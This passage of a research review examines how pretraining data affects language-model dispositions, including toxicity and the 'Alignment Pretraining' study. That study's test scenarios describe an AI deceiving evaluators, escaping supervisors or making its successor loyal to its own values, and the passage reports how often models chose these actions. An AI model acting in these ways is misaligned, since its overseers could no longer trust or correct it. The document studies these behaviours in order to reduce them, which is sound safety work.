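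A completion prompt gives the model the start of a text and lets it continue. In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) used questionnaire statements such as "I don't talk a lot." as openings. They scored the continuations with a zero-shot classifier, a model that has not been trained on labelled examples of the trait. It estimates whether a text supports a statement such as "This response is characterized by extraversion".

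When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its trait scores closely matched those of held-out text from its own training source, with distances of 0.03 to 0.10 between the distributions. With the questionnaire openings, the distances rose to between 0.14 and 0.63. Karra and colleagues consider the prompted scores a better guide to the model's personality, since most unprompted text is factual and has little personality to detect. For a data ablation, it is at least as reasonable to prefer the unprompted scores, because unprompted text reflects the corpus, while an opening such as "I don't talk a lot" introduces a quiet speaker whom the researchers chose.

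Response length also distorts scores on free text. The classifier tended to rate long passages as neutral because they mix different traits with plain facts. Scoring only the first sentence of GPT-2's responses changed the distribution of every trait. A corpus that made a model more long-winded could therefore appear to make it less agreeable or less open.

Researchers also have to decide what to do with incoherent output. Suppose two base models each give 20 flattering responses in 100 attempts, all of them coherent, but one model gives 90 coherent responses in total and the other gives 50. If researchers discard the incoherent responses, the flattery rates become 22 and 40 percent. The difference comes entirely from coherence, which training data also affects.

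| Method | Main distortion | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | Preference for a letter, number or position | Report each order separately, and include reversed statements |
| Few-shot examples | The examples supply a persona | Repeat with examples that lean the other way |
| Completion prompts | The opening supplies a topic and a speaker | Compare with unprompted text |
| Free text with a classifier or judge | Length, genre and discarded responses | Score fixed lengths, and report the share discarded |

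The checks take little compute compared with training, but they multiply the number of scores. If different methods rank the corpora differently, the disposition is not yet measurable at that model size.

### Measuring tone

Tone is part of how a model writes, so it is natural to measure it in free text. For base models, the studies above roughly measure warmth through Karra and colleagues' agreeableness scores, and moral stance through GPT-4o's ratings of whether a response defends a value. Neither measure was designed to compare corpora, and neither covers hedging, the use of phrases such as "may" and "it seems".

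The Core Sentiment Inventory comes closer to a dedicated test of tone. In *Beyond BFI*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave models 5,000 common nouns and verbs in English and 5,000 in Chinese, and asked whether each word made them think more of "comedy" or "tragedy". The optimism score is the share of words that a model assigns to comedy in both of two shuffled runs. On the English words, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.73 and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.45. The scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text that the models later wrote, a kind of evidence that most questionnaires lack.

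All six models in that study were post-trained, and the test requires following instructions about a list of words. A version for base models could put each word in a short sentence and compare the probabilities of "comedy" and "tragedy" after it. Researchers would have to show again that the result predicts the tone of generated text, because in a base model it might only reflect how often the words appear together.

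A similar comparison could measure hedging. After "Regular exercise", a model assigns probabilities to "improves health" and "may improve health", and the log of their ratio would show which wording is more likely. But whether hedging is appropriate depends on the evidence, and a model that has learned less should hedge more. The test would therefore need to use facts that all the models under comparison have learned, so that a difference in knowledge isn't mistaken for a difference in tone.

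### Fixing the persona

A base model's behaviour can be measured even though the model has no fixed speaker. In the formula at the start of this section, P(flattery | *z*, prompt) is well defined for any persona *z* that a prompt can establish. It is open to dispute whether the base models in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues lacked this structure or whether a taste for mushroom ravioli was too thin a persona to reveal it.

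Hsu and colleagues provide evidence for the second explanation. They used answers from 272 Taiwanese university students to seven questionnaires, covering traits such as empathy, loneliness and life satisfaction. They tested seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received a student's answers to one questionnaire and predicted that student's answers to the others. The researchers then compared the correlations between traits in the models' predictions with those among the students.

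Larger models reproduced the human pattern more closely. The largest base model in each of the two families matched the student sample almost as closely as two random halves of that sample matched each other. The tuned models exaggerated the links between traits more than the base models did. A slope of 1 means the correlations were as strong as in people, and a higher slope means they were stronger. For Llama 3 8B, the slope was 1.00 for the base version and 1.35 for the tuned version. For Qwen2.5 14B, it was 1.28 for the base version and 1.53 for the tuned version.

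*MindShift* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It gave models the MMPI, a clinical questionnaire, with prompts that described a personality, and checked whether the scores moved in the expected direction. For large instruction-tuned models, they did at least 95 percent of the time, and versions without instruction tuning were only about 4 percent less accurate on average. This test is easier to pass than a test of convergent validity because the prompt describes the trait outright.

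Both studies measure how well a model imitates a described person, which is arguably a capability. Better training should make a model imitate a lonely student more accurately without changing the model's own dispositions. The method also works less well on models as small as those developers use as proxies. Even after instruction tuning, models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters produced correlations only about half as strong as the students'.

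For a data ablation, the most relevant persona is the one that post-training will try to establish. Researchers can prompt a base model to continue as an AI assistant and measure what it does, as Tice and colleagues did by prefixing their scenarios with "AI assistant". This tests what the corpus has taught the model to expect of such a character. It doesn't measure the other term of the formula, which is how readily the model adopts that character without being told to. In the example of the critic and the salesperson, a test with the persona fixed would find no change, even though the overall flattery rate rose by 16 points. Whether this omission matters depends on how firmly later training keeps the model in one persona.

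## Toxicity filtering: a disposition measured before and after post-training

Toxicity is the main disposition that pretraining data ablations have measured. For years, researchers have compared pretraining corpora by how often the resulting models write insults, threats and slurs. They can test a base model without first specifying a persona, because an insult is toxic whoever the model is writing as. Some also tested their models after post-training and found that the corpus that makes the base model more toxic can produce the better finished model.

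### Why toxicity was measurable early

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced a test that later studies still use. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and gave a model the first half as a prompt. For each prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, a classifier that websites use to moderate comments, then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

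Even very small models produce such text. GPT-1, with 117 million parameters, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 60 percent of the harmless prompts. GPT-3, with 175 billion, did so for 50 percent. Drawing 25 continuations also makes a rare behaviour easier to see. If each one has a probability *p* of being toxic, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵, so a *p* of only 2.7 percent gives 50 percent. (Real prompts differ in risk, so this is a rough conversion.)

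Scores on the test depend strongly on training data. Further training on non-toxic web documents cut GPT-2's toxicity rate on harmless prompts from 48 to 23 percent, and further training on toxic ones raised it to 77 percent. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) looked for the text responsible using influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training text contributes to a behaviour. It could find text that makes a billion-parameter model toxic by using a proxy model with 7.5 times fewer parameters.

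Large developers adopted the method early. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a Google language model, used the same prompts and classifier. It found that the toxicity of the continuations closely followed that of the prompts, so the persona still affects the measurement. A model given half of a hostile sentence tends to finish it in the same voice. Reporting results for harmless and toxic prompts separately reduces this problem.

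The classifier makes mistakes too. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgments and found 88 percent agreement on text written by people, but 80 percent on text written by GPT-2. Such classifiers also tend to overrate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". If a corpus led a model to write more about gay people, the model could therefore get a worse score without being more hostile. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end after December 31, 2026, so researchers will no longer be able to score new models on the same scale as most of the results below.

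### Writing toxic text and recognising it

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues reported what was then the largest published set of pretraining data ablations. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age of the text, its sources and the filters. To filter out toxic text, they removed every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold. The most lenient threshold kept 98 percent of C4, a web corpus, and the strictest kept 61 percent. An inverse filter discarded the 8 percent of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. A separate quality filter favoured documents that resemble Wikipedia and books.

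The researchers measured how often each base model wrote toxic text. They also fine-tuned each model to recognise hateful or offensive text and tested it on three datasets. Models trained on the most strictly filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it, while models trained on inverse-filtered data were the best at recognising it on every dataset. The strictest filter also lowered question-answering scores by an average of 2.7 percent, although part of that loss may come from having less training text.

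The quality filter improved recognition by about 2 percent and helped with most kinds of questions, but it made toxic writing more common. Books may be part of the reason, since the filter rates them highly and they contain more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. Books can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality documents also increased toxic writing. A developer who tested only capabilities would have adopted the quality filter without noticing its effect on toxicity.

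Longpre and colleagues also ran an ordinary data-mixture ablation, removing one source at a time from the Pile, and measured a disposition among other things.

| Source removed | Share of the corpus | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | Change in recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.4% | – |
| Wikipedia | 2% | 49.4% | −0.4% |
| Books | 7% | 43.5% | −1.3% |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 7% | 42.1% | −1.5% |
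| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 27% | 46.2% | −1.9% |

Each row comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. If the result for Wikipedia is real, a small amount of neutral text can noticeably restrain a model's language.

The researchers concluded from the trade-off that developers should favour recognition of toxic text during pretraining and rely on later methods to curb toxic writing. They did not test whether a model trained on more toxic text would end up less toxic.

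### The result after detoxification

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran that test on Olmo-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters. They mixed clean text from C4 with posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the data. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so having less of it could not explain any harm. They trained on each mixture with two seeds, using 20 to 26 billion tokens per run. All 12 runs together took at most about 2,300 H100 hours.

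As expected, base models trained on more 4chan text were generally more toxic. The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies. The scores below are for Toxigen, a set of prompts about minority groups. They run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic text.

| Pretraining data | Base model | After DPO |
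|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 38.9 |
| 10 percent 4chan | 49.5 | 27.5 |

A developer who compared only the base models would choose the clean corpus and end up with a finished model that scores 11 points worse. Prediction loss also slightly favoured the clean corpus (2.60 versus 2.62), so it would not have prevented the mistake. The reversal was larger on RealToxicityPrompts, where the base models scored 31.2 with clean data and 46.1 with 4chan data. After DPO, they scored 29.7 and 13.0.

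The arithmetic behind a reversal is simple. Let *b* be a base model's toxicity and *r* the amount that post-training removes, so the finished model scores *b* − *r*. The ranking of the two corpora reverses if:

*r*_toxic − *r*_clean > *b*_toxic − *b*_clean

DPO lowered the Toxigen score of the model trained on 4chan by 22.0 points and that of the other model by 2.5. The difference of 19.5 points is more than twice the initial gap of 8.1 points. A test on the base model measures *b* but not *r*, which also depends on the data.

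Other treatments gave reversals of very different sizes. Steering, in this table, means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
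| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The toxic corpus had an advantage of only 1.7 points with supervised fine-tuning, which could easily be chance with two seeds per mixture, but a large advantage with steering. Weak steering of the model trained on 4chan gave both less toxicity on Toxigen and a lower loss than strong steering of the clean model. So a developer needs to know which treatment will follow to predict whether the ranking of two corpora will reverse.

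Adding toxic text to the pretraining data helped only up to a point. With DPO, toxicity on Toxigen was lowest when 4chan made up 15 percent of the data, and toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was lowest at 10 percent. Toxicity rose again at 20 percent. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment.

They also attacked the models with adversarial prompts, which an algorithm optimises to draw out harmful replies. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80 percent of the time on both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46 percent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 percent on the one trained on 4chan. The test used only 200 prompts, so the gap between the two steered models could be due to chance.

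### A clearer representation of toxicity

To explain the reversal, Li and colleagues point to how models store concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. Models have more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and changing one concept disturbs others. The researchers call this overlap entanglement. For a concept with direction *v*ᵢ, a vector of length 1, they define it as:

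*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

An entanglement of 0.8 means that moving a model's activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the direction of an unrelated concept, so a strong correction would damage the model's other abilities. If toxicity had a more distinct direction, later training or steering could suppress it with fewer side effects.

The researchers first tested this idea on a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns in four internal dimensions. When four of the patterns were rare in the training data, they were more entangled than the others. As the researchers added examples, the rare patterns' entanglement fell towards the average for the rest, about 0.8.

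A probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect toxicity from the activity of a single attention head. In Olmo-1B, probes were about 1 percentage point more accurate on average when the model was trained on 25 percent 4chan than when it was trained without 4chan (95 percent confidence interval, 0.67 to 1.18). The model trained on 4chan also had more heads from which a probe could detect toxicity very accurately. That may matter more than the average, because steering changes only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

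These results fit the explanation, but the researchers did not show that the clearer representation caused DPO to work better. The persona formula suggests another possibility. Posts from 4chan have a recognisable style, so the model may learn toxicity as the habit of one kind of speaker, and post-training may make that speaker less likely. Researchers could test this by training on the same amount of toxic text scattered through ordinary web pages instead of taken from a single forum. If the persona explanation is right, the reversal should shrink.

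### Removing harmful text or rewriting it

Developers can also keep the information in harmful documents while changing how the documents present it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared these options in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and then built up the training data in steps:

1. Keep only documents with a score of 0.
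2. Add documents with scores from 1 to 3, after another model has rewritten them to explain the risks.
3. Turn the worst documents, with scores of 4 and 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons.
4. Add educational articles on why such requests are harmful.

The measure was attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Fulfilling harmful requests is a different disposition from toxicity, since a model can give dangerous instructions politely. Among base models, attack success was 44 percent with standard pretraining and 11 percent with safety pretraining. It was near zero for all the models after they received the same safety training.

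The difference came back when the researchers trained the finished models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The problems contained nothing harmful, but training on them undid much of the safety training. The table shows attack success afterwards and the average score on nine capability benchmarks.

| Pretraining data | Attack success | Capability average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
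| Safest documents only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten documents | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% | Not reported |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The capability averages differ by less than 1 point, so they would not have helped a developer choose. Neither would a safety test straight after post-training, since every model passed it. Removing all the harmful text gave a worse result than leaving it in, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding, although the difference of 5 points is modest.

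Maini and colleagues got the lowest attack success rate, 8.4 percent, by also inserting a warning tag at random places in harmful documents during pretraining. As the model generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam considers several continuations at once and drops those most likely to be followed by the tag. Introducing the tag only during fine-tuning left attack success at about 30 percent.

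Some of the same researchers then asked when to make these changes. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They started each model on safe documents only and added the rewritten documents, refusals and tags after 0, 20, 60 or 100 percent of training, so the 100 percent model never received them.

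| Stage | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on math | About 20% | 0% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe documents was the least safe, and the pattern was similar after instruction tuning, so the result did not reverse as it did for toxicity. The results may differ because of what was measured, since a model that has never seen a harmful request can use clean language and still comply with one. The comparison models also differed, having seen thousands of refusals rather than raw abuse.

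The best starting point depended on which of the two methods was used to generate text, even though the weights tested were the same. A disposition score therefore describes a model together with its sampling method, and developers should test with the method they plan to use.

Each pretraining run used 32 H100s for six or seven days, or roughly 5,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning used about four H100s for four hours, which adds around 0.3 percent to that total. At this scale, developers who have already pretrained a candidate need little extra compute to give it some post-training before they test it.

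### Beyond toxicity and small models

The evidence for the reversal in toxicity comes from models with about 1 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews open studies of filtering harmful and toxic text and notes that all of them used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. There is one similar result from a larger model, for a different disposition. Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than a model trained without them.

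Filtering works differently when the aim is to remove knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models lacked that knowledge and resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. The researchers suspect that exposure to bad data helps only with tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Facts about pathogens come from a few documents, so a model trained without them has little to reveal. This hypothesis comes from comparing separate studies, and nobody has tested both kinds of filtering in one experiment at that size.

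Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that removing text can make a later behaviour easier to teach. They removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, then trained the largest ones to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained on data with individual medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. A model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

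Rathi and Radford argue that this does not contradict the toxicity results. To refuse health questions, a model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text mostly uses words that also occur in harmless text, so the model needs examples to tell the two apart by how the words are used. In support, they found that filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

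By this reasoning, flattery should behave more like toxicity than like medicine, because praise uses ordinary words and is often appropriate. A corpus with plenty of flattery might produce a base model that flatters more but that developers can correct more easily. Li and colleagues leave other dispositions for future work, but their design could be used to test this by varying the share of flattering text and measuring flattery before and after the same post-training.

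## Alignment Pretraining: four 6.9-billion-parameter models compared on misalignment

Toxic language can appear in almost any text a model writes. Deceiving a developer or resisting shutdown is harder to observe, because most documents and conversations give a model no opportunity to do either. Tice and colleagues built a test that creates these opportunities. In each question, the model plays an AI with something to gain from misbehaving and chooses between two actions.

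*Alignment Pretraining* tested four 6.9-billion-parameter models for misalignment after pretraining them on different amounts of text about AI. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action between 9 and 51 percent of the time. After identical post-training, the range was 13 to 35 percent.

### The alignment prior

The web contains a lot of writing about AI, from novels in which machines turn on people to technical papers about systems that cheat on their tests. A model that learns to predict this text also learns how AI systems tend to behave in it. Developers later tell the model that it is an AI assistant. If it then behaves like the AI systems in its training text, descriptions of bad behaviour by AI will have helped cause more of it. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

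*Alignment Pretraining* defines a base model's alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that it draws from when a prompt gives it a particular persona. In the notation used for personality tests, this is P(misaligned action | *z*, prompt), with the persona *z* fixed as an AI. Suppose the AI escapes in 40 percent of the training stories where it could escape its supervisors. A model that predicts these stories perfectly has a 40 percent prior of misaligned action in that situation, no matter how harmless the rest of its training text is.

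The same reasoning suggests a remedy, since stories about well-behaved AI should lower the prior.

### Four sets of training data

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included longer documents and higher-quality text.

| Model | Change to the training data |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None |
| Filtered | Most text about AI removed and replaced with repeats of other documents |
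| Misalignment documents | About 5.5 billion tokens added about AI systems that misbehave |
| Alignment documents | About 5.5 billion tokens added about AI systems that behave well |

The researchers wrote a blocklist for the filtered model. Some terms were enough on their own to remove a document, including fictional machines such as HAL 9000, the names of AI companies, and technical words such as "transformer". Others counted only in combination, such as "robot" and "dangerous" in the same document. The researchers tuned the list on 529 hand-labelled documents. They wanted it to catch all 230 in which an AI or another nonhuman mind comes into conflict with people, while removing less than 10 percent of the training data. The list flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the midtraining data.

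A list this broad also removes text that has little to do with AI. One flagged document is a podcast transcript that is mostly an advertisement for a networking course. The filtered model was therefore trained without some ordinary writing about software, biology and military affairs, which may have contributed to its results. Tice and colleagues think the list is too crude for a commercial model, but it suited their question of whether text about AI matters at all.

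The added documents made up about 1 percent of the training tokens. Other language models wrote them, in forms such as research papers, news articles, lectures and film synopses. Each describes an AI in a situation from the test and explains why it took one action and rejected the other. There were 14.9 million documents in total, or about 2,800 of each kind for every question they were based on. That comes to roughly 2 million tokens per question for each model that received them.

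### The test

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 questions from published texts about AI safety. It based 2,671 of them on blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, and the other 1,503 on a textbook by Hendrycks, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The researchers had documents written only for the first group, so that they could use the textbook questions to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

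In one question, the model has to design its own successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers have specified, or it can take the misaligned action, which is to make the successor loyal to the model's own values while convincing evaluators that it follows the specification. The misaligned actions are meant to be tempting because they offer things useful for almost any goal, such as resources or continued operation.

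The researchers gave each base model a line stating that it was an AI, then the scenario and the two options, and the model answered with a letter. They used four wordings, each with both orders of the options, and averaged the eight results.

Alignment Pretraining checked the labels by giving the test to GPT-5.2, a much more capable model from OpenAI. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when told to choose as a misaligned AI would. The labels are therefore clear to a capable model, although a few are debatable. In one question, a user asks whether the AI has undisclosed instructions that affect its answers, and the developer has told it not to reveal them. The test labels keeping them secret as misaligned, but some developers would want the AI to do that.

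### Results before post-training

| Base model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misalignment documents | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Alignment documents | 9.2% | 5.9% |

The alignment documents had by far the largest effect, and their effect was nearly as large on the textbook questions. Filtering also lowered the misalignment rate on both sets. The misalignment documents raised the rate by 6 points on the questions they were based on but barely changed it on the textbook questions. In these four models, the evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment therefore comes mainly from filtering.

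Tice and colleagues suggest that adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones because their alignment documents often show an AI considering the misaligned action and turning it down. The filtered model would have no such example to follow, since it has read almost nothing about AI in these situations.

The unfiltered model's 45 percent misalignment rate is hard to interpret, because a model that could not tell the options apart would score 50. A preference for whichever option comes first would also pull the average towards 50, and this model had the strongest such preference of the group. But the preference was too weak to explain much. For most prompts, the base models chose the first option between 40 and 60 percent of the time. If a model picked the first option automatically on 20 percent of questions and had no position preference on the rest, it would choose the first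 option 60 percent of the time overall. A total misalignment rate of 44.7 percent would then imply a rate of 43.4 percent on the other questions, so correcting for the bias changes the result by about 1 point.

The model trained with alignment documents chose the aligned option more than 90 percent of the time, so models of this size can distinguish the options after training on relevant text. Training data can therefore affect results on this test. Nobody has shown the same for the yes-or-no risk questions in the 255-model study. However, the models in that study were smaller, answered without an AI persona, and were not trained on text chosen to change their answers.

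### Results after post-training

All four models then received the same post-training, based on the published recipe for Olmo 3. This began with training on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation on more than 250,000 pairs of replies. The researchers repeated the test with different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The table covers the article questions.

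| Model | Before post-training | After, no role given | After, "AI assistant" | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misalignment documents | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Alignment documents | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

The model with alignment documents kept most of its advantage after post-training. With no role given, it chose the misaligned action 22 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model, down from 36 points before post-training. On the textbook questions, it chose the misaligned action 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 29.2 percent for the unfiltered model.

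Before post-training, the model trained on misalignment documents had a misalignment rate 6 points higher than the unfiltered model's. Post-training lowered its rate by 24 points and the unfiltered model's by 10, so it ended with the lower rate. As with toxicity, the model that started out worse improved more. A developer who ranked the four datasets by base-model scores would have put the misalignment documents last, but they came second after post-training.

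These results show that the effects of the pretraining data persisted through a post-training recipe that did little to reduce misalignment. The recipe left the filtered model's misalignment rate unchanged and raised the rate of the model with alignment documents by 4 points. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch between the recipe's safety examples, which mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic content, and the test, which concerns deception and the pursuit of power. They also left out the reinforcement learning stage of the Olmo 3 recipe to keep the work simple and save compute for pretraining.

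The researchers also tested the finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. When given no role, it chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, close to the 13.2 percent for the model trained with alignment documents. Olmo 3 cannot have learned from those documents, because larger Olmo 3 models helped write them, so a low score is evidently possible without them. But Olmo 3 had also trained on about ten times as much text and gone through the full training recipe, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

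The researchers trained the finished models further on 1.86 million harmless conversations about programming and multiple-choice questions. This did not restore the old misalignment rates, and each model generally kept the rate it had after post-training. When the researchers instead trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, all four became broadly misaligned, and no version of the pretraining data gave consistent protection. This harmful training also raised the models' misalignment rates on the two-option test, which supports the test's validity by showing that it detects misalignment that arises in another way.

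### Adding the documents late

To find out when the documents matter most, the team trained more models. Some received the documents only during midtraining, where the documents made up about 1 percent of 50 billion tokens. Others received them afterwards, in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens, half of which came from the documents. Both used about 500 million tokens of documents, a tenth of the amount in the original runs. The table again covers the article questions, after post-training and with no role given.

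| When the model read the documents | Misalignment documents, base | Misalignment documents, finished | Alignment documents, base | Alignment documents, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Extra stage at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Documents had larger effects on base models when they came later in training. Misalignment documents in the extra stage also raised the misalignment rate on the textbook questions from 40 to 68 percent. This is much better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment than the original run. A model trained on the misalignment documents late remained worse than the unfiltered model after post-training, so the reversal disappeared too.

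It is unclear why early exposure should have such a different result. The model that read misalignment documents throughout became substantially less misaligned during the first 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, although the documents' share of the data had not changed. Tice and colleagues checked their setup and found no obvious mistake. They mention the toxicity results of Li and colleagues as a possible parallel. The difference could also be specific to one training run.

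Training on alignment documents throughout produced the worst of the three base models but the best finished model, narrowly ahead of the one given the extra stage. That stage used only about 1/550 of the whole run's training compute.

### How close the documents were to the test

Each article question has about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces the same situation and makes a choice. The documents paraphrase both options, so a model cannot simply memorise the correct letter. But it could answer by recalling what AI systems do in that situation, without any general tendency to behave well. The researchers deliberately kept the documents this close to the questions to produce the strongest effect they could.

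The textbook questions rule out the narrowest version of this explanation, because they describe situations that the documents were not based on and the rate still fell from 40 to 6 percent. However, the same model wrote both sets of questions to the same pattern, in which an AI can either inform its human overseers and accept a disadvantage or quietly gain an advantage. A model could learn from the documents that the AI always informs its overseers, and apply that rule to both sets. The effect therefore extends to new scenarios of the same kind, but the result doesn't show what the model would do in a conversation or a long task.

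In an experiment with fiction, Tice and colleagues midtrained some models on public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. They midtrained others on stories about a virtuous being named by an invented token, then told those models during the test that they were that being. Both kinds of story worked much less well than the scenario documents. Tice and colleagues say the main reason may be that the scenario documents were similar to the test. They also point out that stories are mostly plot and scenery, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be unable to apply a lesson from an everyday adventure to a decision about its own oversight.

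The base model trained with alignment documents also scored lower than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism and psychopathy in TRAIT, which tests personality through choices in everyday situations. The Big Five traits hardly differed, and post-training removed most of the effect on the darker traits. OpenAI later repeated the experiment with a more capable model and reported in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* that the effect of the alignment documents weakened on tests less similar to them.

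### Multiple-choice practice and single-turn questions

The midtraining data included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the test format. All four models had this practice, so it cannot explain the differences between them. It probably made those differences easier to detect by reducing answers that reflected confusion about the format. A developer who gives the same test to ordinary proxy models that haven't had this practice would likely get results closer to 50 percent.

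Every scenario is a single question with two prepared answers, so the model never has to think of the misaligned action, carry it out or conceal it. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic test would involve long tasks and software tools, which their models could not manage. They chose to train several weaker models on different data instead of fewer models that were capable of sabotage. O'Brien, one of the researchers, later wrote that pretraining from scratch on their budget had forced them to use simple models, and described the benefit of filtering as modest and measured in a simple setting.

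A two-option test is a sensible compromise for a data ablation. It can show that training on one corpus leads a model to expect worse behaviour from an AI than training on another corpus does, but a developer would need other evidence to know how often the finished product will deceive anyone.

### One run per condition

The researchers trained each of the four models only once. They say they lacked the resources to repeat runs with different seeds, and they cite work that found training to be fairly stable across seeds. Their standard errors, mostly 1 or 2 points, measure how much the results vary between the eight differently worded prompts and do not include variation between training runs.

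If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a gap is distinguishable from chance only if it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.8σ. The last column of this table gives the largest σ at which each gap would still pass that test.

| Comparison with the unfiltered model, article questions | Gap | Largest σ |
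|---|---|---|
| Alignment documents, base models | 35.5 points | 12.8 points |
| Filtered, base models | 13.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Misalignment documents, base models | 6.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Misalignment documents, finished models (reversed) | 8.0 points | 2.9 points |

On some capability benchmarks, DataDecide found standard deviations of up to 2 points between seeds in smaller models. Nobody has measured how much misalignment rates vary between seeds on this test. The effect of the alignment documents is unlikely to be chance unless those rates vary several times as much as the benchmark scores. The effect also recurred in related runs. The team trained six base models with alignment documents, added at three different times, with and without filtering, and all six had misalignment rates below 10 percent, though several shared a pretraining run and so are not fully independent.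 The effects of the misalignment documents, including the reversal, could be chance if the variation is only slightly larger than in DataDecide.

### The effect on capabilities

The researchers also gave the finished models seven capability benchmarks.

| Finished model | Average | ARC Easy | PIQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 49% | 85% | 66% | 35% |
| Filtered | 48% | 83% | 65% | 35% |
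| Alignment documents throughout | 45% | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| Alignment documents in midtraining | 47% | 83% | 58% | 37% |
| Alignment documents at the end | 47% | 83% | 63% | 36% |
| Alignment documents throughout, with filtering | 47% | 84% | 66% | 24% |

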